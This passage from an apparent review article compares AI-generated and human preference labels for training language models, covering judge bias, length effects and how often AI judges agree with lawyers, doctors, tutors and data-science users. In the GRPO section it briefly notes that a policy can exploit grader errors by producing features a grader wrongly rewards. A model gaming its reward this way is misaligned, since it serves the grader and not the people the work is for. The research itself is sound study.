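When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Both models' summaries averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model, and raters tended to prefer longer summaries. Adjusting for length removed more than half of each model's lead over the starting model. In the direct comparison, it lowered the preference for summaries from the model trained on AI labels to 47%.

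In this study, a result near 50% can rule out a large advantage for human labels on the tasks tested, but not a small one. By the rule given earlier, 2.63/δ², a researcher would need about 6,600 judgments to reliably detect a true preference of 52%. The whole study covered about 2,000 prompts with three raters each, spread over several tasks.

The AI labels produced these results even though they often differed from the human ones. The judge matched the human label on 78% of the summary pairs where the human labeller was confident, and on about 69% of helpfulness pairs. Reward models trained on AI labels were also worse at predicting new human labels than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness). A less accurate reward model can still produce a better policy, as happened when Lee and colleagues compared two sets of AI labels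 for summaries.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after the length adjustment.

### When the judge is no stronger than the policy

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy, so its labels may have passed on some of its greater ability. To test this, Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Extra-Small label the summaries instead. Its labels matched the human labels only 62.7% of the time, and on 56% of pairs it chose the summary in the same position after the researchers swapped the order. Raters still preferred the policy trained on these labels to the starting model 68% of the time, or 59% after the length adjustment.

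Averaging the judge's labels over both answer orders probably helped. If the judge chooses only by position, the averaged label is near 0.5, and the pair has almost no influence on which answer the reward model favours.

Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, a variant that uses no stored labels or reward model. During training, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the expected score, rescaled to between −1 and 1. Stored labels and reward models become less reliable as the policy changes. Direct RLAIF avoids this problem, but the developer has to run the judge throughout training.

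With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, raters preferred the direct variant's summaries to those of the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. On helpful replies, the direct variant beat the starting model 66% of the time, even though the judge was identical to the starting model. A model can therefore improve by training on its own judgments, at least on a task it already handles well.

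### Imitating the judge instead

A developer with a strong judge could also have it write answers and train the policy to copy them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with training on the judge's preference labels. At the time, developers commonly trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues did the same with several open models, using 10% of their prompts for imitation and the rest for DPO.

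The labels often raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points. But when the researchers trained the same models to imitate GPT-4's answers instead, every model did at least as well. Adding GPT-4's labels after this training improved the models little or not at all. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

One reason is that a label can only favour an existing answer. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The weak model's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the strong model's around the 80th. Training the weak model to imitate the strong model's answers moves it close to the 80th percentile. Training it on labels for its own answers also improves it, but those labels can't reward good answers that it never produces.

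The design of the pairs may also have contributed. Each pair contained one answer from the model being imitated and one from the policy. When GPT-4 was the model being imitated, the policy's answer probably lost almost every time, and pairs like that harmed training in the *AIR* experiments. However, Sharma and colleagues report that their pairs worked better than pairs written entirely by the policy.

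Their objection doesn't directly affect the comparison between human and AI labels, because they trained no model on human labels. It also can't explain Google's result when the judge and the starting model were identical, since there was no stronger model to imitate. But it does matter to a developer with a limited budget, because a language model may need more computation to read two long answers than to write one, even though people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. If a judge knows that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together, it can write the warning itself. Its labels are more useful when it can recognise better answers than it can write, or when the policy is already about as capable as the judge.

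### Labels from a very small model

*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) used a labeller with only 125 million parameters, OPT-125M. The data were about 100,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, which crowd workers had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Tao and Li trained OPT-125M on the human labels for half of the pairs and then used it to label the other half. They trained larger models on that second half, once with OPT-125M's labels and once with the original human labels. A separate reward model scored the larger models' answers.

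The table gives the scores for a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored about 2.2 before any of this training.

| Source of the labels | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M, trained on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, trained on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, with a prompt only | 4.52 |

The small model's labels also produced higher scores for three larger OPT policies and for Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma. But when GPT-4 compared the finished models on 100 prompts, the results were close to even.

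OPT-125M still depended on people, because it had learned from about 50,000 human labels, but it may not have needed that many. When Tao and Li trained it on a sixteenth of the data, about 6,000 labels, the policy trained on its labels scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 for the policy trained on human labels.

OPT-125M agreed with the crowd workers on only 60.6% of pairs, but its labels could still be as good as theirs. If the model and the crowd workers each picked the better answer 73% of the time and made independent errors, they would agree on 0.73² + 0.27², or 60.6%, of pairs. Each would be right in half of their disagreements. By the reward model's scores, OPT-125M chose the better answer in 44.3% of the actual disagreements. In one, a person had asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. OPT-125M chose an answer that recommended kale and broccoli, while the crowd worker chose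 one that only asked what the person meant.

Another of Tao and Li's experiments casts doubt on the test. They trained a policy on OPT-125M's labels, using only the pairs where those labels contradicted the crowd workers'. On average, the reward model rated the chosen answers in these pairs slightly lower than the rejected ones. The policy's score still rose from 2.2 to 4.0, about two thirds of the gain from the full set of labels. The most likely reason is that training began by imitating the chosen answers, most of which were better than the untrained model's own writing. Because the score can rise this much with poor labels, the test can't measure small differences between good sets of labels.

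This helps reconcile the three studies. Imitation can account for much of the improvement, as Sharma and colleagues argue, and both human and AI labels can improve the policy further. The human labels in the other two studies contained many errors, so an AI judge could often disagree with them and still train an equally good policy. This also explains why the judge's size mattered less than expected. At Google, replacing the large judge with the small one cut agreement with people by 15 percentage points but lowered the policy's win rate only from 71% to 68%.

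### Combining human and AI labels

Mixing human and AI labels could work better than using either alone if people and AI judges make different mistakes, but the simplest mixture didn't help at Google. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and AI labels of summaries, and the resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time. The policy trained with human labels alone beat it 74% of the time, and raters preferred the two policies equally.

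For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs, almost all of which contained text written by language models. People checked a small core of these pairs. When the reward model made a mistake on the core, the system looked for similar unchecked pairs and sent them to a group of AI judges. It gave each judge up to eight similar human-labeled pairs as examples. In a later stage without people, the system used reward models trained on the earlier labels to choose which of the remaining pairs to keep and which to send to the judges. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

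The researchers measured how much each of the main steps improved a reward model's average benchmark score on one round of data. Filtering by AI judges alone added 0.1 points, which could be noise, while filtering by people added 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

Much of the value of the human labels came from people checking facts with good tools, so these figures don't show that unaided people are much better than AI judges. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 points when they could use search engines and other language models.

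Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all. The final set has about 260 pairs for every human label. Each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, compared with the $15 estimated earlier for an expert label.

A developer can also route each pair to whichever labeller is likelier to judge it correctly. The Skywork data suggest where the dividing line might be. The researchers relabelled their checked core in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

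| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human guidance and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

People outscored AI judges working alone by 6 points on objective questions and 13 on subjective ones, so a fixed budget for human labels would achieve more if spent on subjective questions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. But the original labels came from people who could use AI tools, which favours the methods that combine people and AI.

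A rule that sends subjective questions to people and objective ones to a model could fail in specialist fields. Whether warfarin and ibuprofen interact is an objective question, but an ordinary annotator and an AI judge may both fail to check it. A better rule would estimate how likely the judge is to have missed something, but this is hard to estimate from the judge's own confidence.

### Correcting a biased judge with a few trusted labels

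Simply mixing AI labels with a few trusted labels fails when the AI labels share a bias, because the many biased labels outweigh the trusted ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the trusted labels to measure the bias and subtract it. Statisticians have long used the same idea in surveys. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 72% of a large set of pairs. On a small set that people have also labelled, the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The judge's bias is about 15 points, so people would probably pick the longer answer in about 57% of the large set.

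Xia and colleagues apply this correction to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = L − (1/n) Σ w · [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(trusted label)]

L is the ordinary average loss on the AI-labelled pairs. The sum runs over the n pairs that have both a trusted label and a label from the AI judge, and ℓ is the DPO loss for one pair under the label in brackets. The weight w adjusts for trusted pairs that come from a different source than the AI-labelled pairs. If the source of the AI-labelled pairs would produce a pair twice as often, that pair counts twice.

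When the two labels agree, the term in square brackets is zero. When they disagree, it is −log σ(−m) + log σ(m), which simplifies to m, where m is the policy's current DPO score difference in favour of the answer with the trusted label. Subtracting this term pushes the policy towards the trusted choice. The push must stay equally strong as m grows to offset the effect of similar mistakes throughout the AI-labelled set.

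Xia and colleagues prove that the error from having few trusted labels depends on ν/n, where ν is the rate at which the judge and the trusted labeller disagree and n is the number of trusted labels. A judge that disagrees half as often therefore needs about half as many trusted labels for the same accuracy.

The test of the method used three AI judges with deliberate biases: towards the first answer, towards longer answers, and towards text that resembled the judge's own. About 20% of the pairs had trusted labels, but these also came from models. A sentiment model labelled film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled summaries and dialogue. The table gives the win rates of the trained models.

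| Task | Grader | Plain mixture | Corrected mixture | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries | GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue | GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The last column shows results with trusted labels for every pair. The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between the plain mixture and those results. The dialogue gains are uncertain because each dialogue figure has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. In a further test on summaries, a corrected mixture with about 1,500 trusted labels did roughly as well as a plain mixture with about 4,400.

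The method could use physicians' labels in the same way, but they would include few examples of rare mistakes. If a judge misses a drug interaction in one pair per thousand, 1,500 expert labels would contain only one or two examples of that mistake. A developer would have to search for such pairs deliberately, as the Skywork team did with its reward model's errors.

### When the judge also grades the result

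Many of these comparisons use an AI model to grade the trained policies. If that model also supplied the training labels, the test favours AI labels over human ones. For example, if the model rates answers with bullet points more highly, a policy trained on its labels learns to use more of them and scores higher in the test. A policy trained on human labels doesn't get this advantage, so it could lose even if its answers were just as good.

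Xia and colleagues also tested DIPO, a method that applies the correction while the policy writes new answers. Claude Haiku supplied the trusted labels. On summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% when Haiku was also the grader, but when GPT-6 Luna graded the same models, the win rate fell slightly, from 67.7% to 67.0%. With trusted labels on 30% of the pairs, the win rate was almost level when Haiku graded, but fell from 68.8% to 63.5% when GPT-6 Luna did. If Haiku had been the only grader, DIPO would have seemed helpful or, at worst, harmless.

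| Study | Who graded the trained models | Separate from the labeller? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | People | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | The model that supplied the labels, with the same prompt | No |
| Tao and Li | A separate reward model, and GPT-4 on 100 prompts | Yes, for the small labellers |
| Xia and colleagues | The source of the trusted labels, and GPT-6 Luna on two tasks | Only GPT-6 Luna |

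In Sharma and colleagues' study, GPT-4 both supplied the preference labels and graded the results, which should have favoured the policies trained on its labels. Those policies still did not outperform the ones trained to imitate GPT-4's answers, which makes the finding more convincing. However, GPT-4 may also favour answers that resemble its own, which would help the policies that imitated it.

Human graders can also favour one side. Google's raters may have shared some tastes with the people who supplied the human labels, such as a liking for longer summaries. This would have helped the policy trained on human labels, so the near-tie is better evidence for AI labels than it would have been with an AI grader. Lee and colleagues did use a language model for a small part of the evaluation, to help choose which saved version of each policy to test.

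### What comparisons with ordinary labellers leave open

None of these studies used doctors, lawyers or engineers to label answers in their own fields. Crowd workers labelled the conversations, and the Skywork annotators were trained but not specialists. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their result to medicine, law and employment, where they think carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

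Experts may be harder for an AI judge to match than crowd workers. The crowd labels in Tao and Li's experiment seem to have contained many mistakes, which made it easier for a small model to do as well. If experts made fewer mistakes, a policy trained on the same AI labels could be noticeably worse than one trained on the experts' labels.

Using more AI labels could make up for their lower accuracy if their errors are independent. If seven independent judges are each right 73% of the time, their majority vote is right about 91% of the time, but voting can't correct a mistake that all seven share.

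The way developers select pairs can hide this difference. The Skywork annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and discarded any they couldn't decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say some pairs were too difficult for people without specialist knowledge, and that AI models with tools were the only practical alternative to paying experts. A comparison that leaves out such pairs can't measure how much expert labels would have helped on them.

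## How often AI judges agree with doctors, lawyers, teachers and other experts

Comparing trained models is expensive, so researchers in specialist fields have more often just checked how frequently an AI judge chooses the same answer as people with relevant knowledge.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a physician and an AI judge each read 100 medical answers alongside revised versions and choose between the two.

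| | Judge picks revision | Judge picks original | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician picks revision | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Physician picks original | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the physician agree on 78 of the 100 pairs, but both usually pick the revision. The physician picks it 80% of the time and the judge 90%. A judge that picked the revision at random 90% of the time would still agree with the physician on about 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.15. The judge preferred the original in just 4 of the 20 pairs where the physician thought the revision was worse.

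Kappa also depends on how researchers record the choices. If they shuffle each pair and record "first" or "second" instead of "revision" or "original", each label comes up about half the time. The agreement expected by chance then falls to 50%, and the same 78 matching choices give a kappa of 0.56. This kappa compares the judge with a coin toss instead of with a general preference for revisions. Most of the studies below report raw agreement.

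Experts disagree with one another, so no judge can match all of them. If 70% of physicians would choose answer A and 30% would choose answer B, two physicians picked at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. A judge that always chose A would agree with a randomly picked physician 70% of the time. An AI judge can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no more expertise than they do.

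### Law

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 US lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to choose between pairs of answers, and collected 1,530 choices in total. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and included advising a client on the terms of a merger and finding weaknesses in a court motion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers and was told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. The researchers counted the answer with the higher intended quality as the better one.

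The lawyers chose the intended better answer 66.9% of the time. AI judges chose it 60% (GPT-5.4) to 89% (Claude Opus 4.8) of the time, so some seem to have done better than the lawyers. However, that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored higher than every lawyer and every model.

To find out how much length mattered, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. This time they replaced the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

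before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length. This estimate is very uncertain, and some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal answer may cover more of the problem. The experiment involved only lawyers, so it can't show how much of Claude's 89% came from length.

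Two lawyers who compared the same two quality levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time. They usually saw different versions of the answers, which would lower their agreement, but the figure is still very low. If every lawyer independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time, two lawyers would agree on 55.7% of pairs. The lawyers apparently shared little beyond a general preference for the higher level or for longer answers.

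Yang and colleagues also measured how closely each judge's ranking of the three quality levels matched the lawyers' ranking, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.375 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.611. The smaller model's choices were also easier to predict from surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. It may have matched the lawyers better partly because it responded to these features, and a developer who chose a judge by agreement alone would not notice this.

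The same lawyers scored answers with rubrics, which many developers use to produce preference labels. The higher-level answer got the better score only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The two answers earned the same points on about three quarters of the criteria. Each rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, versus 1.9 minutes for a direct comparison.

All eight AI judges also did better when they compared answers than when they used the rubrics. GPT-5.4 gave the excellent answers more points for good features than the intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4 on average) but took off more for faults (3.0 against 1.9), so the intermediate answers scored slightly higher overall. Different rubrics might have worked better, but a developer can't assume that a rubric written by lawyers will rank answers as lawyers would.

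Agreement was much higher on a second legal benchmark. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law, with tasks ranging from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most of the answers against it. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the final labels on 86.9% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for the older GPT-4o.

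The students are less experienced than the lawyers in the US study, and the researchers made agreement easier by keeping a pair only if its scores were clearly different and the student agreed with the automatic label. In a separate check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79% of the time with ties included and 84% without them. Because the benchmark kept only pairs that were easier to agree on, Claude's higher figure of 86.9% doesn't mean that it judges legal answers better than people do.

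Agreement also varied by task. GPT-5.5 matched the labels on 93% of pairs that tested legal knowledge but on only 73% of those that involved a decision, such as predicting a prison sentence. Its overall score of 83.7% is therefore a poor guide to how well it would label sentencing questions.

### Medicine

The medical evidence is older and less encouraging. For *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three general practitioners with four to five years' experience compare answers to 1,026 questions about medical images. The doctors chose the better answer on six criteria, including accuracy, relevance and overall quality. The researchers then tested 32 models as judges.

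OpenAI's o1 had the highest agreement, at 68.9%, and the best open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, reached 65.3%. Five models built specifically for medicine scored between 51% and 58%, barely better than guessing. Most of these were small, so their poor results don't prove that medical training is useless for a judge. The legal evidence on specialist training is mixed. On LegalRewardBench, LegalOne-8B, a model trained for Chinese law, scored 74.7%. Two general models of similar size scored 67.4% and 65.8%, but a third, Qwen3-8B, scored 75.7%.

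These results probably understate what current judges can do, since the models date from 2023 to early 2025. The questions were also harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that at most two of five small models could answer. Every question came with an image, so some errors may come from misreading a scan rather than misjudging the text. The health-coaching practitioner described earlier agreed with an AI judge on 77.5% of 80 text-only pairs, but that set was much easier.

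Ding and colleagues provide little evidence of how well the doctors agreed with one another. They found that at least two of the three doctors agreed on each of 84 uncertain cases, which is bound to happen when three people choose between two answers. They also report full agreement on most of the six criteria, but they give no agreement rate for the whole set, so it is hard to say how far o1's 68.9% falls short of what another doctor would achieve.

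### Teaching

A good tutor often withholds the answer, so teaching is a useful test of whether a judge can look beyond correctness. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) compared tutors' replies to students who had made a math mistake. In one example, a student gives 99 as the value of 6 times 9 + 2. The annotators preferred the reply "Great try! What was your first step?" to an explanation that multiplication comes before addition, because the question led the student to find the mistake.

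GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels on 58% to 66% of 337 pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. Detailed guidelines gave the best results, and combining the three models raised agreement only to 67%. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the differences between the best prompts could be due to chance. Petukhova and Kochmar concluded that the models were not reliable enough to label data on a large scale.

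The four annotators had degrees in computer science or language processing, and the study doesn't describe them as teachers. Experienced teachers might have disagreed with them, for example about when to tell a struggling student the answer. Although the task is a specialist one, the result isn't evidence of how often AI judges agree with specialists.

A small model trained for the task did better than the general judges. Petukhova and Kochmar trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on pairs of replies. Some pairs were made by having a language model improve one aspect of a reply, and others were ranked using an existing set of human ratings. The model agreed with people on 74% of a slightly larger test set, compared with 64% for a general reward model with 8 billion parameters. The training pairs cost little to make, but people first had to work out what a good reply looked like.

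### Data science

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, compared AI judges with people who were judging work on their own problems. Users of an online platform uploaded data and a question, and two AI agents each produced a full analysis with code, charts and a written report. The users chose one without knowing which model had made it. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes. The researchers gave 500 of the pairs to three AI judges, which agreed with the users 66.2% of the time (GPT-5.6 Luna), 67.2% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 66.6% (MiMo V2.6 Pro).

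Nobody checked the users' expertise, although the users presumably knew what they wanted from their own data. Each pair has only one human vote, so the judges' 67% can't be compared with how often users agree with each other.

The disagreements followed a pattern. This table shows how often users and judges chose the analysis with a particular feature:

| Feature of the chosen analysis | Users | Average of the three judges |
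|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| More tool calls (steps such as running code) | 60.6% | 67.9% |

Users gave more weight than the judges did to what they could see in the report, and less to the work behind it. But the 500 pairs may not be typical. Across all 2,038 votes, users chose the longer report only 50.4% of the time.

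In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one analysis had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct one in 68% to 78% of these pairs, compared with 41% for the users. In one case, the data followed subjects over time, some of whom left before the outcome was known. All three judges favoured GPT-5.6 Terra's analysis. Two of them explained that it accounted for the missing outcomes and didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The user preferred another analysis with stronger charts.

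Here the AI judges may have been right and the person wrong. A statistician would probably agree with the judges in the example, but no statistician reviewed the 37 pairs, and it was the judges who had decided which analyses were more correct. When the labels come from ordinary users, a disagreement rate of one third doesn't show that the judge was wrong a third of the time.

The judges disagreed with the users on a third of the pairs, enough to change which models looked best. Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models by the users' votes and again by each judge's votes. The correlation with the users' ranking was 0.64 for Claude, 0.54 for MiMo and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna, even though all three judges agreed with the users on almost the same share of pairs.

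### More reasoning or more information

Letting a judge reason for longer before it decides does not always make it more accurate. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested this on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. The models sorted text into categories instead of comparing answers, but experts had supplied the correct labels and written detailed instructions. Four models averaged 64% to 69% accuracy when they answered directly. Asking them to think step by step lowered those averages by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

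Models trained to reason at length did only slightly better than ordinary models. Tseng and colleagues compared two of them with the best ordinary models. Only one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was significantly better, on two of the five datasets and only when the ordinary models had also reasoned step by step.

Discussion among three models helped more. For up to two rounds, each model saw the others' labels and reasons and could change its own. Accuracy rose on all five datasets, and by the end the models agreed almost completely. They were still often wrong, because discussion rarely recovers a correct label that none proposed at the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tended to keep its first label even when another model had the right one. Agreement among AI judges is therefore poor evidence that an expert would agree with them.

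LegalRewardBench repeats some of these tests with newer models and actual preference pairs:

| Judge | Normal prompt | Reasoning turned off | Judge writes a rubric first | Judge sees a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 86.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | not tested | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | not tested | 71.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 86.1% |

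For the two judges tested with and without reasoning, the difference was less than one point. Having judges write a rubric first, much as a planning model does, slightly helped two of the four and hurt the other two. Huang and colleagues suggest that the judges wrote generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and missed the legal issue that decided the case. The weak checklists in the *AIR* experiments had the same problem.

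A reference answer helped all four judges, by 2.8 to 8.3 points, probably because it supplied facts they lacked. Somebody has to write the reference answer, which brings back some of the cost of experts, but it can be reused for every pair of answers to the same question, including answers from later versions of the model.

### Professional writers and revised text

Experts have also ranked the kind of revisions that pipelines use to make preference pairs. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 professional writers in 2024 to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made more than 8,000 edits, many of them to remove clichés and unnecessary explanation. The researchers then gave language models examples of these edits and prompted them to find and rewrite weak passages.

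Experts generally ranked the paragraphs edited by writers first, those edited by models second and the unedited ones last. Labels that always favored the model's revision over the original would therefore have matched the experts' preferences more often than not. This supports using revision as a source of labels, at least for short literary passages and when the model is given professional edits as examples. The experts' preference for the writers' versions also shows that the 2024 models missed improvements that professional writers made.

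### Split experts and hard pairs

The tutoring study shows how much agreement depends on the choice of pairs. Its four annotators all labelled the same 86 pairs, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two people. Kappa was 0.72 overall. It was 1.0, or perfect agreement, on the 22 pairs where earlier ratings had put the replies far apart, and 0.62 on the 64 pairs with similar or equal ratings.

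An AI judge's overall agreement with experts must also depend on how many of the pairs are clear. Suppose a judge matches experts on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones. Its overall agreement is 86% if three quarters of the pairs are clear, but 69% if only one quarter are. The best result in LegalRewardBench, which kept only pairs with a clear gap, was near 86%, and the best result in the tutoring study, where most of the pairs were close, was near 69%. The difference between the two studies may therefore be due mostly to the mix of clear and close pairs, and little to the subject.

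A judge can also get easy pairs right without knowing any medicine, because a careless medical answer is often shorter, vaguer and less organised than a careful one. The warfarin pair lacks these clues. To test for medical knowledge, researchers need pairs in which the worse answer has the attractive feature, like those Yang and colleagues created by reversing the lengths.

Pairs of answers that are close in quality are harder to score because experts disagree about them. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or fatigue, and collecting more labels per pair will average it out. But experts can also want different things. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the intended better answer 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with twenty years or more. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. Or senior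 lawyers may prefer shorter answers, in which case the study counted a reasonable preference as a mistake.

When experts split because they hold different opinions, a majority vote discards information that training could use. Even a judge that always matches the majority gives the same kind of label to a 60–40 split as to a unanimous choice. Soft labels, like those in *Constitutional AI*, can record the split. Researchers could test the accuracy of these labels by comparing the judge's probabilities with the share of experts who chose each answer, which requires several expert labels per pair.

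### From agreement to a better model

Even a careful measurement of agreement can't establish whether training on a judge's labels would improve a model. The agreement rate counts every pair equally, although some pairs matter more in training. For example, two judges could each disagree with physicians on 10% of pairs, one over tone and the other over drug doses. Earlier experiments found that judges with lower benchmark scores sometimes produced better models.

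Huang and colleagues came closest to testing whether agreement matters in practice. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write four answers to each legal question in a sample, then had ten judges each pick the best one. Judges that scored higher on LegalRewardBench also picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. When Claude Opus 4.5 picked the answers, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 51.0 to 54.3.

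Their attempt to train on AI labels was less successful. GPT-5.2 scored answers with the help of reference answers, and the researchers used the roughly 39,000 resulting preference pairs to train Qwen3-8B as a judge. When it was trained to write out its verdicts, its agreement with the benchmark rose from 75.7% to 79.0%. When it was trained to give a numerical score, as most reward models do, its agreement was only 73.0%. Showing the model a reference answer without this training worked better than either, at 82.3%.

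Choosing among four answers from a fixed model is easier than guiding a whole training run, where the answers of the model being trained can drift away from those used to measure the judge's agreement with experts.

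## Training for expert work without expert labels

Four recent projects used AI judges to train models for specialist work. They covered research plans, AI safety experiments, health coaching and Persian medical questions. No human expert scored or ranked answers during training, although experts later checked some of the work.

The health-coaching and medical projects trained on preference pairs with DPO. The other two trained on scores with group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

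### Training on scores instead of pairs

In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and an AI judge, or grader, scores each one. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four answers meet 8, 6, 5 and 5 of ten requirements. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82.

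If a grader gives every answer one point too many, the advantages don't change, just as a preference doesn't change when both scores in a pair rise by the same amount. The policy learns nothing when every answer gets the same score, just as it learns nothing from a tied pair that is discarded. With either method, an error that favours one answer over another misleads the policy.

Ordinary DPO and GRPO differ mainly in when the grader judges answers. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, while in GRPO the grader scores new answers at every step. If the policy produces a feature that the grader wrongly rewards, it will soon produce that feature more often. Experiments with scores therefore show which grader errors a policy can exploit, but the number of steps before quality falls doesn't apply to DPO on stored pairs. The health-coaching project falls between the two because it made new pairs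 in every round.

### Research plans and rubrics from published papers

Nobody can be sure a research plan works until someone carries it out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) worked around this by taking goals and grading criteria from published papers, whose authors had already learned what their projects required.

Llama-4-Maverick read each paper and picked out up to three ideas it considered new. For each idea, it turned the problem the paper's authors had faced into a research goal, wrote a rubric of 15 things a good plan must contain, and summarised the paper's solution. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each rubric to ten items and helped choose the best goal from each paper. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its rubric items repeat requirements in the goal, such as full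 automation. Others cover things the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising the documentation.

The policy, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model, which also saw the rubric and the summarised solution, graded its plans. This extra information makes grading easier than writing. To write a good plan for the documentation project, the policy has to include a stopping rule without being prompted, while the grader only has to look for one. Similarly, a model that wouldn't mention the bleeding risk from warfarin and ibuprofen in its own answer could still check whether another answer mentions it. But the rubric can't help the grader with requirements it leaves out, and it is of limited help in judging whether a proposed stopping rule is any good.

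Goel and colleagues found that small graders were too lenient, so they had the grader start by listing a plan's weaknesses. For each rubric item, the grader then named which of seven general guidelines, if any, the relevant part of the plan broke, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or costing more than necessary. An item counted only if the grader found no violation. The reward was the share of items that counted, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or ignored the required format.

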